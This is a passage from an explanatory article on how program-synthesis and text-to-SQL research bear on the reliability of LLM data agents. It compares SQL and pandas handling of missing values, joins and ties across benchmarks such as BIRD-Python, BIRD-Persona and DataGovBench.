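# What program-synthesis research shows about the reliability of LLM data-analysis agents

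## Questions answered by running a program

A data agent is a language model that answers questions about data by writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding the next step. A user might ask "which region lost the most customers last quarter?" and get back a number, a table or a short paragraph. The code is usually in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or in Python with pandas, a library for manipulating tables. People who could not have written the code themselves have the most to gain from a data agent, but they are also badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

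Semantic parsing, the translation of a natural-language sentence into a program or logical form that a computer can run, goes back to the 1960s. Researchers began using language models for it only recently. Program synthesis, a neighbouring field, is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification of what it must do. The specification may be a logical formula, a handful of input-output examples or a sentence. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers and technical resources, places the translation of questions into SQL within both fields. It adds that techniques such as restricting a model's output to grammatical code carry over directly. It is less clear that the measured error rates and safeguards also carry over, especially to an agent that writes and runs a dozen pieces of code before it answers.

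### The task

Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, give one definition that covers both languages. The model receives a question Q and data D and writes a program P, and running P on D yields the answer A:

Exec(P, D) → A

A program's denotation is the result it returns on particular data. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, illustrates this with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A parser turns the question into the logical form max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), and an executor evaluates that form and returns 7. A person can understand the question without working out the answer, and Liang's framework likewise leaves the language to the parser and the facts to the executor. Because the executor is ordinary database software or a standard interpreter, most of the risk of error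 is in the translation.

Dave and colleagues write the translation as a choice of the most probable query, given the question and the schema S (the list of tables and their columns):

P̂ = argmax Pr(P | Q, S)

The definition also requires correctness, meaning that the result must match the answer the question implies. The query a model is most likely to write can still be incorrect, for example because it counts the wrong rows.

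### One question from table to reply

Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, collected questions about Wikipedia tables, and one of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. The table lists the Summer Olympics. Six of its rows are:

| Country | City | Year | Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Athens | 1896 | 14 |
| France | Paris | 1900 | 24 |
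| USA | St. Louis | 1904 | 12 |
| Greece | Athens | 2004 | 201 |
| China | Beijing | 2008 | 204 |
| UK | London | 2012 | 204 |

The question is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" and the right answer is 2004.

The first step is grounding, which means linking the words of the question to the right tables, columns and stored values. "Greece" is a value in the Country column and "year" is a column header. "Summer Olympics" matches nothing, and the model has to leave it out because every row is a Summer Games. Grounding goes wrong when the data and the question use different words for the same thing. If the column held the code GRE, a search for "Greece" would find no rows. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BIRD question set, gives a real example from a basketball database, where the code C in the position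 column means "center". By the paper's count, 70.1% of BIRD's questions need this kind of explanation of what the stored values mean.

The model then writes the code. In pandas one line is enough:

`games[games["Country"] == "Greece"]["Year"].max()`

The line keeps the rows for Greece and takes the largest year. The logical form that Pasupat and Liang count as correct takes the year from the last Greek row, which gives the same answer only because the table is in date order. They also show a faulty candidate that omits the condition on Greece, so it takes the last row of the whole table and returns 2012, a plausible year from the right column. A wrong result from code that ran without an error message is a silent error. Wrong filter conditions were the largest category of failures in Hu, Hou and colleagues' own tests for both languages, at 32.7% for SQL and 31.7% for Python.

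The interpreter applies the program to the data as they are, so a program can run without an error and still give a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks which Games had the most nations, and the Nations column holds text instead of numbers. Text sorts character by character, so "24" comes after "204", and the program picks Paris in 1900 from the six rows above. BIRD has a column of salaries stored as text, with "US$" and commas that a program must remove before it can take an average. An outdated copy of the file would cause similar errors, even if the code were correct.

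The agent's last step is to report the result to the person who asked, and it can run flawless code and still misdescribe the result in the one sentence that person reads. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 603 questions about 124 data files, follows one agent from question to reply as it tests whether a country's GDP per capita and its life expectancy score have a linear relationship. The agent plans a regression, writes the code, and receives 0.6666363295228102 from the sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It replies that the R-squared value, a measure of how well a straight line fits, is approximately 0.67 and indicates a poor fit. The rounding is harmless, but the word "poor" is not in the output and depends on a threshold that either the question or the model had to supply.

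### The question sets

Early systems ran on hand-written rules. The usual example is LUNAR, which answered questions about a database of moon rocks. Liang recounts how hard such systems were to extend beyond their narrow domains. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, trained a parser on sentences paired with database queries, and it outperformed a hand-crafted one on questions about US geography. Their domain became GeoQuery, which the University of Texas at Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!* describes as having about 800 facts and 880 questions, each with its formal query.

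Writing a query for every question requires experts. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) describes a cheaper alternative, in which only the answers are collected and the learning algorithm searches for programs that produce them. WikiTableQuestions, the source of the Olympics example, uses this approach, with crowd workers writing the questions and other workers answering them from the table. The drawback is that the search can find spurious programs, which return the right answer on the data at hand without computing what the person asked.

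Later datasets returned to written queries on a larger scale. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, and *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) moved to databases with several linked tables. BIRD added large, untidy data. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took its tasks from company-style databases and the project code around them.

| Question set | Year | Questions | Data | Simplifications |
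|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 1996 | 880 | one database, about 800 facts | a single subject |
| WikiTableQuestions | 2015 | 22,033 | 2,108 tables | one table, sufficient for the answer |
| WikiSQL | 2017 | 80,654 | 24,241 tables | one table, simple queries only |
| Spider | 2018 | 10,181 | 200 databases | no vague questions, no outside knowledge |
| BIRD | 2023 | 12,751 | 95 databases, 33.4 GB | outside knowledge given as hints |
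| Spider 2.0 | 2024 | 632 | 213 databases, 744 columns each on average | annotators removed ambiguity |

The last column matters as much as the sizes. Yu and colleagues report that they avoided ambiguous questions. Instead of asking "What is the most popular class at University X?", where "popular" could refer to ratings or enrolment, they asked for the class with the largest number of students. They also rewrote abbreviated column names such as "stu_id" as ordinary words, and gave each system the values that belonged in the query, so it only had to put them in the right slots. These choices were reasonable for a study of complex queries, but they removed much of the grounding problem.

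These sets also differ from ordinary use in how their questions were written. For WikiSQL, a computer generated random queries with stilted matching questions, which workers then paraphrased. For BIRD, when a reference query returned nothing, experts changed the question until the query returned a result. Spider 2.0's annotators wrote their instructions from existing SQL. In each case, someone already had a working program when they settled the final wording, whereas a manager who types a question into a data agent does not.

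### Language models that write and run code

Two papers had general-purpose language models write Python for an interpreter to run. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) showed a model a few word problems worked out as short programs, then had it write programs for new ones. It compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in prose and does the arithmetic itself. On a standard set of grade-school problems, the programs solved 72.0% and chain-of-thought solved 65.6%. The gap widened when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought fell to roughly a third of its earlier score, while the programs still solved about 61%. In 16 of 25 cases the researchers inspected, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for small and large numbers, so the errors came mainly from the arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts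 Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found an average gain of around 12% over chain-of-thought across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

Both results are about calculation. When a program is run, the interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to formulate the problem. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an interpreter runs a program as written even when the program is wrong.

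Gao and colleagues remark that one could also run the code piece by piece and feed the results back to the model. For simplicity they ran each program once, at the end. Data agents take the other course. In the definition that Lei and colleagues give, the agent has a question Q, a database interface I and a body of code C. It changes the code, runs it and reads the observation

O<sub>k</sub> = execute(C, I, Q)

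and it repeats this until it has a final result. The last observation is the answer.

An agent runs a series of programs instead of the single program P, and the model writes each one after reading what the earlier ones returned. This can help a good deal. For example, unlike a one-shot translator, an agent can list the values in the Country column before it filters on "Greece". But the agent can also make grounding, coding and execution errors or misread the output at every turn, and if an intermediate table is wrong, the next program runs on wrong data. Some Spider 2.0 tasks require a transformed database instead of a reply, so the mistake may remain in the data after the agent has finished.

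### Correct with respect to a specification

Program synthesis has something that looks like a cure, since some of its methods deliver a program together with a proof. What they prove is a relation between the program and a specification. For the Olympics question a suitable formula would be that, for every table D,

P(D) = max { r.Year : r ∈ D, r.Country = "Greece" }

The pandas line above satisfies the formula on any table with numeric years and at least one row for Greece. If the question is about France instead, and the table includes the Winter Games and ends in 2012, the formula gives 1992, the year of the Albertville Winter Games. As of 2012, France had last held the Summer Olympics in 1924. A program proven to satisfy the formula will still return 1992 every time, because the proof is sound but the formula, which somebody had to derive from an English sentence, is wrong.

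Examples are a weaker kind of specification because more than one program always fits them. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, is the best-known product of synthesis from examples. The user types the wanted output for a row or two, and Excel looks for a text-editing program that reproduces it, then uses that program to fill in the rest. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) treats question answering on tables in the same way, inferring a program from pairs of inputs and outputs. Given "Athens, Greece" → "Athens" and "Beijing, China" → "Beijing", a synthesizer may choose a program that returns the text before the comma or one that returns the first word. Both fit the examples, but the second wrongly returns "St." for "St. Louis, USA".

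An English question supplies neither a formula nor an example, and results on BIRD show how much it can leave unclear. BIRD comes with hints that explain terms and stored values. People answered 92.96% of the test questions correctly with the hints and 72.37% without them. GPT-4, the strongest single model in the 2023 study, fell from 54.89% to 34.88% without them. In a related experiment by Hu, Hou and colleagues on a corrected version of BIRD, the model first asked about whatever seemed unclear, and a second model with access to the reference query replied in plain language. The accuracy of Qwen3-Max rose from 63.10% to 80.05% in SQL and from 63.43% to 73.21% in Python. Some of that gain may come from replies that gave away part of the solution, but people also scored higher on BIRD when they had more information.

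During training, a reference query makes it possible to check whether a program's result is correct. Zhong and colleagues trained their parser with a reward of −2 for an invalid query, −1 for one that ran but returned the wrong result, and +1 for the right result. Telling −1 from +1 requires the reference result, which is not available once the system is in use. Running the code then identifies only the invalid queries. *LYNX* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), which explicitly treats data analysis as program synthesis, faces the same limit. Its agents generate a program, run it, diagnose the errors and revise. Because execution feedback cannot detect programs that are "executable-but-incorrect", they finally check the program against the original intent, but this check depends on a model's reading of an English sentence.

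### Carrying a result over

A failure rate measured on one system is informative about another only if the questions, data, model and scoring are comparable, and they seldom all are. Lei and colleagues compare the 21.3% of Spider 2.0 tasks that their best agent solved with scores of 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD. The two older scores come from methods built on GPT-4, while the Spider 2.0 agent was built on o1-preview. The scoring also differs, since Spider 2.0 counts completed tasks, some of which end in a transformed database. The new tasks are plainly harder, but the comparison cannot show how much of the drop comes from larger schemas, longer queries or the need to work in steps. Such figures also go out of date quickly. On Spider 2.0-Lite, the version that asks for a single query, the best system in the 2024 paper reached 5.7%, and Xia and colleagues report up to 51.13%. On BIRD,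 the highest published test result had risen to 81.67% by the time of Dave and colleagues' survey.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more useful. *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing* (2023) moved GeoQuery to Python using a hand-written environment that behaves exactly like the original system, so the questions, the facts and the scoring by denotation did not change. Hu, Hou and colleagues kept the model and corrected the reference answers, which raised Qwen3-Max's Python score from 55.28% to 63.43%, so about eight points of its apparent failure were due to errors in the benchmark.

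Methods need a different test, based on whether their assumptions still hold. By 2018 parsers scored above 80% on GeoQuery and on a similar set about flights, but the same queries appeared in training and testing, so a system could do well by memorizing templates. On Spider, which has new queries over new databases in testing, the best parser that Yu and colleagues tried matched the reference query 12.4% of the time. A method may also rely on how a question set was made. Rejecting any program that returns nothing is a sensible rule on BIRD, because its makers adjusted the questions until every reference query returned something. But when an accountant asks which invoices were paid twice, an empty table may be the correct answer.

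## SQL and Python as target languages

Most of the older measurements concern SQL. Data agents often write pandas instead, because much of the data people want to analyse is in CSV or Excel files rather than a database, and because the analysis may go on to include a regression or a chart. A SQL query describes the rows to return, and the database engine chooses the steps. A pandas program has to list the steps in order, from reading the files and converting the columns to merging, filtering and sorting. pandas also has different defaults from SQL for handling missing values, and several of them are the reverse of SQL's.

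### Three customers and two averages

A company keeps this table of customers:

| Customer | Plan | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A | paid | 100 |
| B | trial | 40 |
| C | (missing) | 60 |

A manager asks for the average revenue, excluding trials. In SQL the obvious query is

`SELECT AVG(revenue) FROM customers WHERE plan <> 'trial'`

In SQL, a comparison can be true, false or unknown, and any ordinary comparison with a missing value (NULL) is unknown. The WHERE clause keeps only rows whose condition is true. Customer A meets the condition that the plan differs from "trial", and B does not. C's plan is missing, so the comparison is unknown and the query drops that row, returning an average of 100.

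The pandas line looks like a word-for-word translation:

`customers[customers["plan"] != "trial"]["revenue"].mean()`

On an ordinary text column, it keeps A and C and returns (100 + 60) / 2 = 80. Neither program raises an error, and a manager who sees only one of the two numbers has no reason to doubt it.

The right number depends on why C's plan is missing. If the company leaves the field blank until a new customer chooses a plan, C is probably on a trial and 100 is the better answer. If C is an old account that predates trials, the answer should be 80. Either language can produce either number. Adding `OR plan IS NULL` to the SQL condition gives 80, and adding a `notna()` condition to the pandas filter gives 100. But the question does not mention missing plans, so unless the model checks for them, the answer depends on how the language handles missing values by default.

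In pandas, the result also depends on the column's type. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* describes a new default type for text, called "str". According to pandas' guide to the change, functions such as `read_csv` now produce this type automatically, and it marks a missing entry as NaN ("not a number"). A missing value in such a column always compares as unequal, as NaN does elsewhere, according to pandas' *Working with text data*, so the filter keeps C. The older default, a general-purpose "object" column, also gives 80.

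Pandas also has a type called "string", separate from "str", which a program has to request. It marks missing entries with `pd.NA`, and a comparison with `pd.NA` returns `pd.NA`, much as a comparison with NULL is unknown in SQL. A row filter treats that result as false, so C drops out and the average is 100. Compound conditions also work as they do in SQL. According to pandas's guide to missing data, "true or NA" is true, because it would be true whatever the missing value was. However, the behaviour of `NA` is experimental and may change, according to its entry in the pandas reference. A printed table gives a clue to which type is in use, since missing entries appear as `NaN` in "str" columns and `<NA>` in "string" columns.

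The installed version can matter too. Suppose a model tidies the plan names before it filters, and also remembers to exclude missing plans:

`plan = customers["plan"].astype(str).str.lower()`

`customers[plan.notna() & (plan != "trial")]["revenue"].mean()`

Before version 3, pandas's `astype(str)` converted missing values into the string "nan", according to the pandas migration guide. In those versions, the check for missing plans finds none, so C stays in and the result is 80. Version 3 preserves the missing value, so the same two lines return 100. A model that learned pandas mostly from older code may write a precaution that works or has no effect depending on which version is installed.

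### Grouping, joining and sorting

It would be convenient if pandas simply kept missing values where SQL dropped them, but when a program groups rows the roles are reversed.

| Operation | SQL | pandas default | To match SQL in pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter text with "not equal" | drops missing values | keeps them | add a `notna()` condition |
| Group by a column | puts missing values in a group of their own | drops them | set `dropna=False` |
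| Inner join on a column | missing keys match nothing | missing keys match each other | remove missing keys first |
| Sort in ascending order | SQLite puts missing values first | puts them last | set `na_position="first"` |
| Sum when there are no values | returns NULL | returns 0 | set `min_count=1` |

If the manager asks for revenue by plan, SQL returns 100 for paid, 40 for trial and 60 for customers whose plan is missing. By default, `groupby` in pandas omits the last group, so the total is 140 instead of 200. Hu and colleagues found this error in BIRD-Python, their matched benchmark for the two languages. One task was to list schools in Riverside with an average mathematics score above 400, together with their funding type. The model's pandas code grouped the rows by school name and funding type, which silently removed every school with a blank funding type, while the SQL reference kept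 them.

Joins on missing keys can do more damage because they add rows. pandas' *Comparison with SQL* warns that when both key columns contain missing values, pandas matches those rows with each other, unlike a usual SQL join. Suppose 200 orders and 50 rows in the customer table have no customer number. An inner join in SQL leaves them all out, but a pandas merge pairs each of the 200 orders with each of the 50 customer rows. This produces 10,000 rows, so any total computed afterward counts those orders 50 times.

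Order matters most when a program returns only part of a list. One BIRD-Python question is which five cities have the lowest enrolment in grades 1 to 12. The SQL reference and the model's pandas code both sorted by enrolment correctly, but several cities were tied at the cut-off and neither program broke the tie, so the two lists differed. The mismatch comes from the question, which has no single answer without a rule for ties, rather than from either language.

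SQL and Python also differ in how they handle type conversion and division by zero. SQLite, the database engine that BIRD uses, often converts text to a number automatically, where Python raises an error or needs an explicit conversion. Division by zero gives NULL in SQLite, but in a pandas column it gives infinity, or NaN when the numerator is also zero. A pandas program that looks for the highest rate may therefore return an infinite one.

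### The same tasks in both languages

To measure how these differences affect accuracy, Hu and colleagues built BIRD-Python from the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. They first checked the SQL references. Three language models agreed on 1,193 of them, and experts working separately reviewed the other 341, correcting 259 and confirming 82. They then exported the databases to CSV files, had three models write Python versions of the references, and kept the versions whose results matched the SQL results. They refined 370 cases by hand, most often because of data types and formats. Each tested model received the table definitions, the question and BIRD's hints, and wrote one program.

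A language model judged whether each result was equivalent to the reference, and the researchers found its judgments consistent with those of three experts on a sample of 600. The model ignored formatting differences such as column order. It also ignored duplicates, so a list with entries repeated by a faulty merge could still pass.

These are the results on the corrected questions for a selection of the models:

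| Model | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| TableGPT2 (7B) | 19.82% | 34.03% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 35.95% | 52.93% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 45.83% | 61.60% |
| Qwen3 (7B) | 53.19% | 61.22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 56.58% | 59.45% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 60.10% | 61.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.52% | 62.32% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.43% | 63.10% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra reasoning smaller models need to write explicit steps. The strongest models do as well in Python as in SQL, but size (in brackets, in billions of parameters) is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters, scores almost 16 points lower in Python than in SQL, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores eight points lower. TableGPT2, a model built for tables, does badly in both languages. Training on the right kind of code probably matters as much as size.

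The wrong filter conditions mentioned earlier make up about a third of failures in both SQL and Python. They come from gaps in the question, such as vague dates and implied thresholds, which a model has to fill in either language. Errors in procedural logic account for 17.5% of the Python failures but only 0.3% of the SQL failures. Errors in selecting rows (21.2%) and columns (16.6%) make up a larger share of the SQL failures, often because of a clause that limits the list or removes duplicates. Part of this difference may come from how errors are labeled, because a mistake in choosing the top five rows can look like a bad LIMIT clause in SQL and a faulty step in Python. These percentages are shares of failures, so they do not measure how likely a question is to fail.

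Two features of the design favour SQL. First, the Python references had to reproduce the SQL results, including the database's treatment of missing values and ties, which a SQL program follows by default. In the three-customer example, a reference made this way would return 100, and a pandas program that returned 80 would be marked wrong even if the company wanted C included. Second, the Python instructions prohibited function definitions and `lambda` expressions, the short unnamed functions that pandas programmers often use to transform a column, while the SQL instructions had no comparable ban.

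However, Hu and colleagues tested the Python models on clean data and gave them full table definitions. These advantages are often missing in practice. A folder of CSV files, for example, usually comes with column headers at best.

### Supplying what the question left out

If Python does worse than SQL mainly because questions omit details, supplying those details should close the gap. Hu and colleagues tested this with the Logic Completion Framework, the clarification experiment described in the previous section. Qwen3-Max served as the oracle, the model that is given the reference program and answers the tested model's questions.

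One task is to find the three lowest rates of eligibility for free meals among students aged 5 to 17 in continuation schools. The model asked which value in the schools table's `StatusType` column marks a continuation school, and how to handle missing values and division by zero. The oracle replied that the definition was in a different column of a different table, and that the query should include only rows with a known meal count and an enrolment above zero. This corrected a grounding error and kept missing rates out of the results, where SQLite would otherwise have sorted them first.

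| Model | Python alone | Python with oracle | SQL alone | SQL with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (7B) | 53.19% | 71.19% | 61.22% | 71.38% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 60.10% | 72.49% | 61.80% | 72.75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.43% | 73.21% | 63.10% | 80.05% |

For the two smaller models, the extra information closes the gap. Hu and colleagues conclude that the languages reach parity once the context is complete, but this does not hold for their largest model, Qwen3-Max, which started level in the two languages and ended almost seven points better in SQL. The oracle's answers may explain some of that difference. Its instructions required it to name the columns and values the program needed, and it drew on references whose logic was originally SQL, so a strong model could turn an answer into a query almost clause by clause.

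More than a quarter of the Python programs still failed with the oracle's help. The oracle only answered the model's questions, so a model that failed to detect missing values in a column got no instructions for treating them. Most questions were about constraints and boundaries, such as which rows to include, and very few were about the form of the output. Larger models' questions still covered business rules, presumably because training cannot reveal what a particular school district means by a term.

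### How the question is phrased

People who know a database well tend to ask different questions from people who do not. *BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy by using GPT-5.2 to rewrite every question in BIRD-Python in two ways. Given the original question and its reference SQL, the model wrote a business-style version in everyday terms and a schema-explicit version that named tables, columns and stored values. For example, the schema-explicit version of "How many students are presidents?" was an instruction to count the rows of the member table whose position equals President, using non-null member identifiers.

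Hill and colleagues tested nine models on three phrasings of each task (the original and two rewrites), in two languages and with three descriptions of the database. After they excluded 18 faulty items, 1,516 tasks from 11 databases remained, which gave 9 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 1,516 = 245,592 evaluations. These provide less evidence than the same number of independent evaluations would, because the results for one task under different conditions are closely related. The researchers allowed for this in their statistical analysis.

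SQL was more accurate for eight of the nine models. Averaged over all conditions, its lead ran from 3.4 points for GLM-4-32B to 21 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The phrasing of the question made a larger difference than the choice of language:

| Model | Business-style, pandas | Business-style, SQL | Schema-explicit, pandas | Schema-explicit, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.8% | 64.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
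| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.6% | 61.6% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 56.5% | 52.0% | 80.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.3% | 57.5% | 83.1% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 55.6% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 47.6% | 47.6% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.4% | 56.8% | 84.3% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.5% | 54.4% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.6% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 89.7% |
| All nine | 49.4% | 56.1% | 76.6% | 88.9% |

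With BIRD's original wording, accuracy was 55.3% for pandas and 63.4% for SQL, much closer to the business-style figures. In this test, then, about half the answers were wrong for the people who most need a data agent.

Explicit questions helped SQL more than Python. SQL's average lead grew from 6.7 points to 12.3, although for GPT-5-Mini it shrank from 11.4 to 8.5. This counts against the view that Python's disadvantage comes from missing information, since the explicit questions supplied much of it. Hill and colleagues suggest that named tables, columns and conditions map directly onto the clauses of a query. A pandas program also has to manage intermediate tables and preserve the shape of the output, and an explicit question written from SQL gives little help with either. Their analysis of query structure fits this explanation. Questions that involved more columns widened the gap for eight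 of the nine models. Nested queries are hard in both languages but caused relatively less difficulty in pandas, perhaps because a program can work through them one step at a time.

Some of the gap comes from code that crashes. The three Qwen models' pandas programs raised errors about 20% of the time, against 4 to 5% for their SQL. An agent that can read the error and try again might recover many of those answers. GPT-5-Mini had nearly equal error rates of 2.2% and 1.9%, so its ten-point gap comes almost entirely from code that ran but gave wrong results. For Gemma-4-26B, the one model that did better in pandas, 16.4% of SQL queries failed to run, often because of bad syntax or columns that did not exist, against 9.8% of pandas programs.

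The explicit questions averaged 58 words and the business-style ones 14. The additional words specified which column to use, how to break ties, what to do with missing values and how to sort the output, so the phrasing result does not justify advice to write in a more technical style. Hill and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Separating style from content would require two versions of equal length with the same information, which they leave to future work.

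They did run one control. Their Persona Score measures how explicitly a question names what the reference query needs:

PS = (1/|T|) Σ r<sub>t</sub>

T is the set of table names, column names and literal values in the reference SQL, and r<sub>t</sub> runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely some phrase in the question matches item t. The score averaged 0.567 for business-style questions and 0.960 for explicit ones. It still predicted accuracy for all nine models after the researchers controlled for how many of these items a question named. They take this as evidence against the objection that explicit questions do better only because they give away more names. But the score is close to the proportion of needed names that appear in the question. Of two questions that name the same number of items, the one with the higher score leaves the model fewer gaps to fill. The result is therefore quite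 consistent with the objection.

Human reviewers checked 150 randomly chosen tasks and found only eight whose business-style version did not let them infer every requirement of the expected output. This suggests that most of the questions were answerable, although the reviewers could see the reference SQL, which made the requirements easier to infer.

Richer descriptions of the database hardly improved accuracy. Hill and colleagues tested plain table definitions, a catalogue of value ranges, examples and missing-value rates, and a third version that added descriptions written by GPT-5.2. Across the three, accuracy stayed between 60.2% and 60.8% in pandas and between 68.9% and 70.4% in SQL. BIRD's column names are mostly readable already, and some of the models may have seen its public databases in training, so a private database with abbreviated column names could give a different result.

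### Public files, and the opposite result

Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Analysis in the Wild* that Python far outperformed SQL. Their benchmark, DataGovBench, uses files from government open-data portals such as Data.gov. Its 178 datasets average about 210,000 rows per table, the largest table has 11.9 million, and more than a third of the datasets have several tables. The benchmark has 211 question-answering items, 116 of which contain a series of sub-questions. The researchers compared the languages on the 145 items with text answers, leaving out those that require a chart.

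Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 54.5% of those correctly in Python and 24.1% in SQL. GPT-4o answered 30.3% correctly in Python and 14.5% in SQL. The SQL queries had more syntax errors and more often used the wrong column. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the nine models in BIRD-Persona, where SQL did better than Python, so the choice of model alone cannot explain the reversal.

| | BIRD-Persona | DataGovBench |
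|---|---|---|
| Data | 11 curated databases, exported to CSV for pandas | public CSV files |
| Origin of the references | SQL, then Python to match | Python |
| Scoring | a language model, ignoring format | exact match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in SQL | 74.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in Python | 67.4% | 54.5% |

In each benchmark the language of the original references came out ahead. For DataGovBench, language models wrote Python programs to answer the candidate questions, and human annotators then corrected the code and confirmed the answers. If a file contained the three customers from the start of this section, a reference answer made this way could easily be 80, and a SQL query that returned 100 would count as wrong. The selection criteria also favoured Python. A dataset qualified only if pandas' `read_csv` function could read at least one of its CSV files, and a question was kept only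 if the annotators could settle on working Python for it. One filter worked against Python, because the researchers discarded 114 questions that seemed too easy after all four models' Python answers agreed.

However, different conventions are unlikely to account for a 30-point gap, and the data probably matter more. BIRD's records are already in tables with declared types. Public files contain numbers stored as text with commas, such as "1,234,567", and dates with the day before the month. pandas has functions for parsing these, though they are easy to misuse. A SQL query on the same data has to clean it and answer the question in one statement. Some DataGovBench questions also require several transformations in a row, which suits a program made of steps.

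The treatment of ambiguity differed too. Hasegawa and colleagues removed 354 of their 1,840 candidate questions because more than one answer was plausible, for example when a table had both a calendar year and a fiscal year and the question asked for "the year". If vague questions hurt Python more than SQL, as Hu and colleagues argue, removing them would help Python. Exact matching is also stricter than a judge that overlooks format, and it may have rejected some SQL answers that were right in substance.

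It is unclear how much each of these explanations contributes, because the two benchmarks differ in all of these ways at once. A fair test would give both languages the same files and questions, have a person decide in advance how to treat each missing value and tie, and score the answers against those decisions. Until someone runs that test, the results suggest only that SQL is safer for data already in a well-kept database and Python is safer for files that need cleaning first. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better in both languages, but the defaults of SQL and pandas are the same whichever model writes the code.

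DataGovBench also shows that the accuracy of a model's pandas code depends on how the data is presented to it. In the simplest setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the first ten rows of each table and answered 31.0% of all 211 items correctly. Accuracy fell to 27.5% when it was given up to 200 rows and a summary of column types and missing values. It was 36.0% with a compact description of each column, which included the range of numerical columns, the categories of categorical ones, the first and last dates, and the share of missing values. Adding a step in which a model reviewed the output, and up to three attempts to repair code that crashed, raised accuracy to 39.3%. The description presumably helped because it includes details that the program has to handle explicitly but that may not show up in the first ten rows, such as a column that mixes text and numbers.

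Wrong or missing filters made up 32.4% of that full system's remaining failures. A typical file has separate rows for men, women and the total, so a program that adds up the whole column without filtering counts everyone twice. Failures to convert or reshape the data came second at 23.2%.

The older work on SQL assumed that the hardest part of the task is turning a question into the right conditions on the data. That also holds for agents that write Python, since filter errors account for roughly a third of failures in BIRD-Python, in both SQL and Python, and in DataGovBench. The older work also assumed that the software applies one fixed set of rules to missing values, join keys and order, which fails for these agents because they may use both SQL and pandas in a single task. If an agent excludes trials in the SQL query that loads the customers, it reports 100, but if it loads all three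 customers and excludes trials in pandas, it reports 80. An agent can also create missing values that weren't in the source. If it merges the customers with a separate list of plans and keeps customers who have no match, their plan becomes NaN, and a later filter for "not trial" counts them all as non-trial customers.

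## Running code to catch errors

Whether the agent in that example reports 100 or 80, its code runs without an error. Other mistakes stop a program at once. If a query asks for a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message. *TAHOE* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system, divides failures into syntax errors, which the database engine rejects, and semantic errors, which it does not. Its example of a semantic error is a query ending in `LIMIT 1`, which returns one row when the user wanted every tied row.

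Semantic parsers have used failed runs to discard bad programs, and data agents use them to repair programs. Both methods raise accuracy, but they also change the mix of errors that remain, because a program that runs without crashing may still be wrong.

### Discarding programs that fail

A language model writes a program piece by piece, and decoding is the procedure that chooses the pieces. Beam search, a common form of decoding, keeps the k most probable partial programs at each stage instead of committing to one. Execution-guided decoding, a method from 2018, adds a test to this search:

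1. Extend each partial program with its most probable next pieces.
2. Run every extended program that is complete enough to run.
3. Discard any that fail to parse, raise an error or return nothing.
4. Keep the k most probable of the rest, and repeat until the programs are complete.

The most probable complete program then supplies the answer.

For the WikiSQL question "How long did Joyce Jacobs portray her character?", a parser produced `SELECT years WHERE character = Joyce Jacobs` (WikiSQL's shorthand omits the table name). The query is valid, but it matched no rows because Joyce Jacobs is the actor. With execution guidance, the parser correctly produced `WHERE actor = Joyce Jacobs` instead.

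The original experiments covered WikiSQL, GeoQuery and ATIS, a set of questions about airline flights. These are the test results in execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the program's result matches the reference result:

| Question set | Parser | Ordinary decoding | Execution-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Pointer-SQL | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| WikiSQL | Coarse2Fine | 78.4% | 83.8% |
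| ATIS | template-based | 32.6% | 37.6% |
| ATIS | sequence-to-sequence | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GeoQuery | template-based | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| GeoQuery | sequence-to-sequence | 72.5% | 75.0% |

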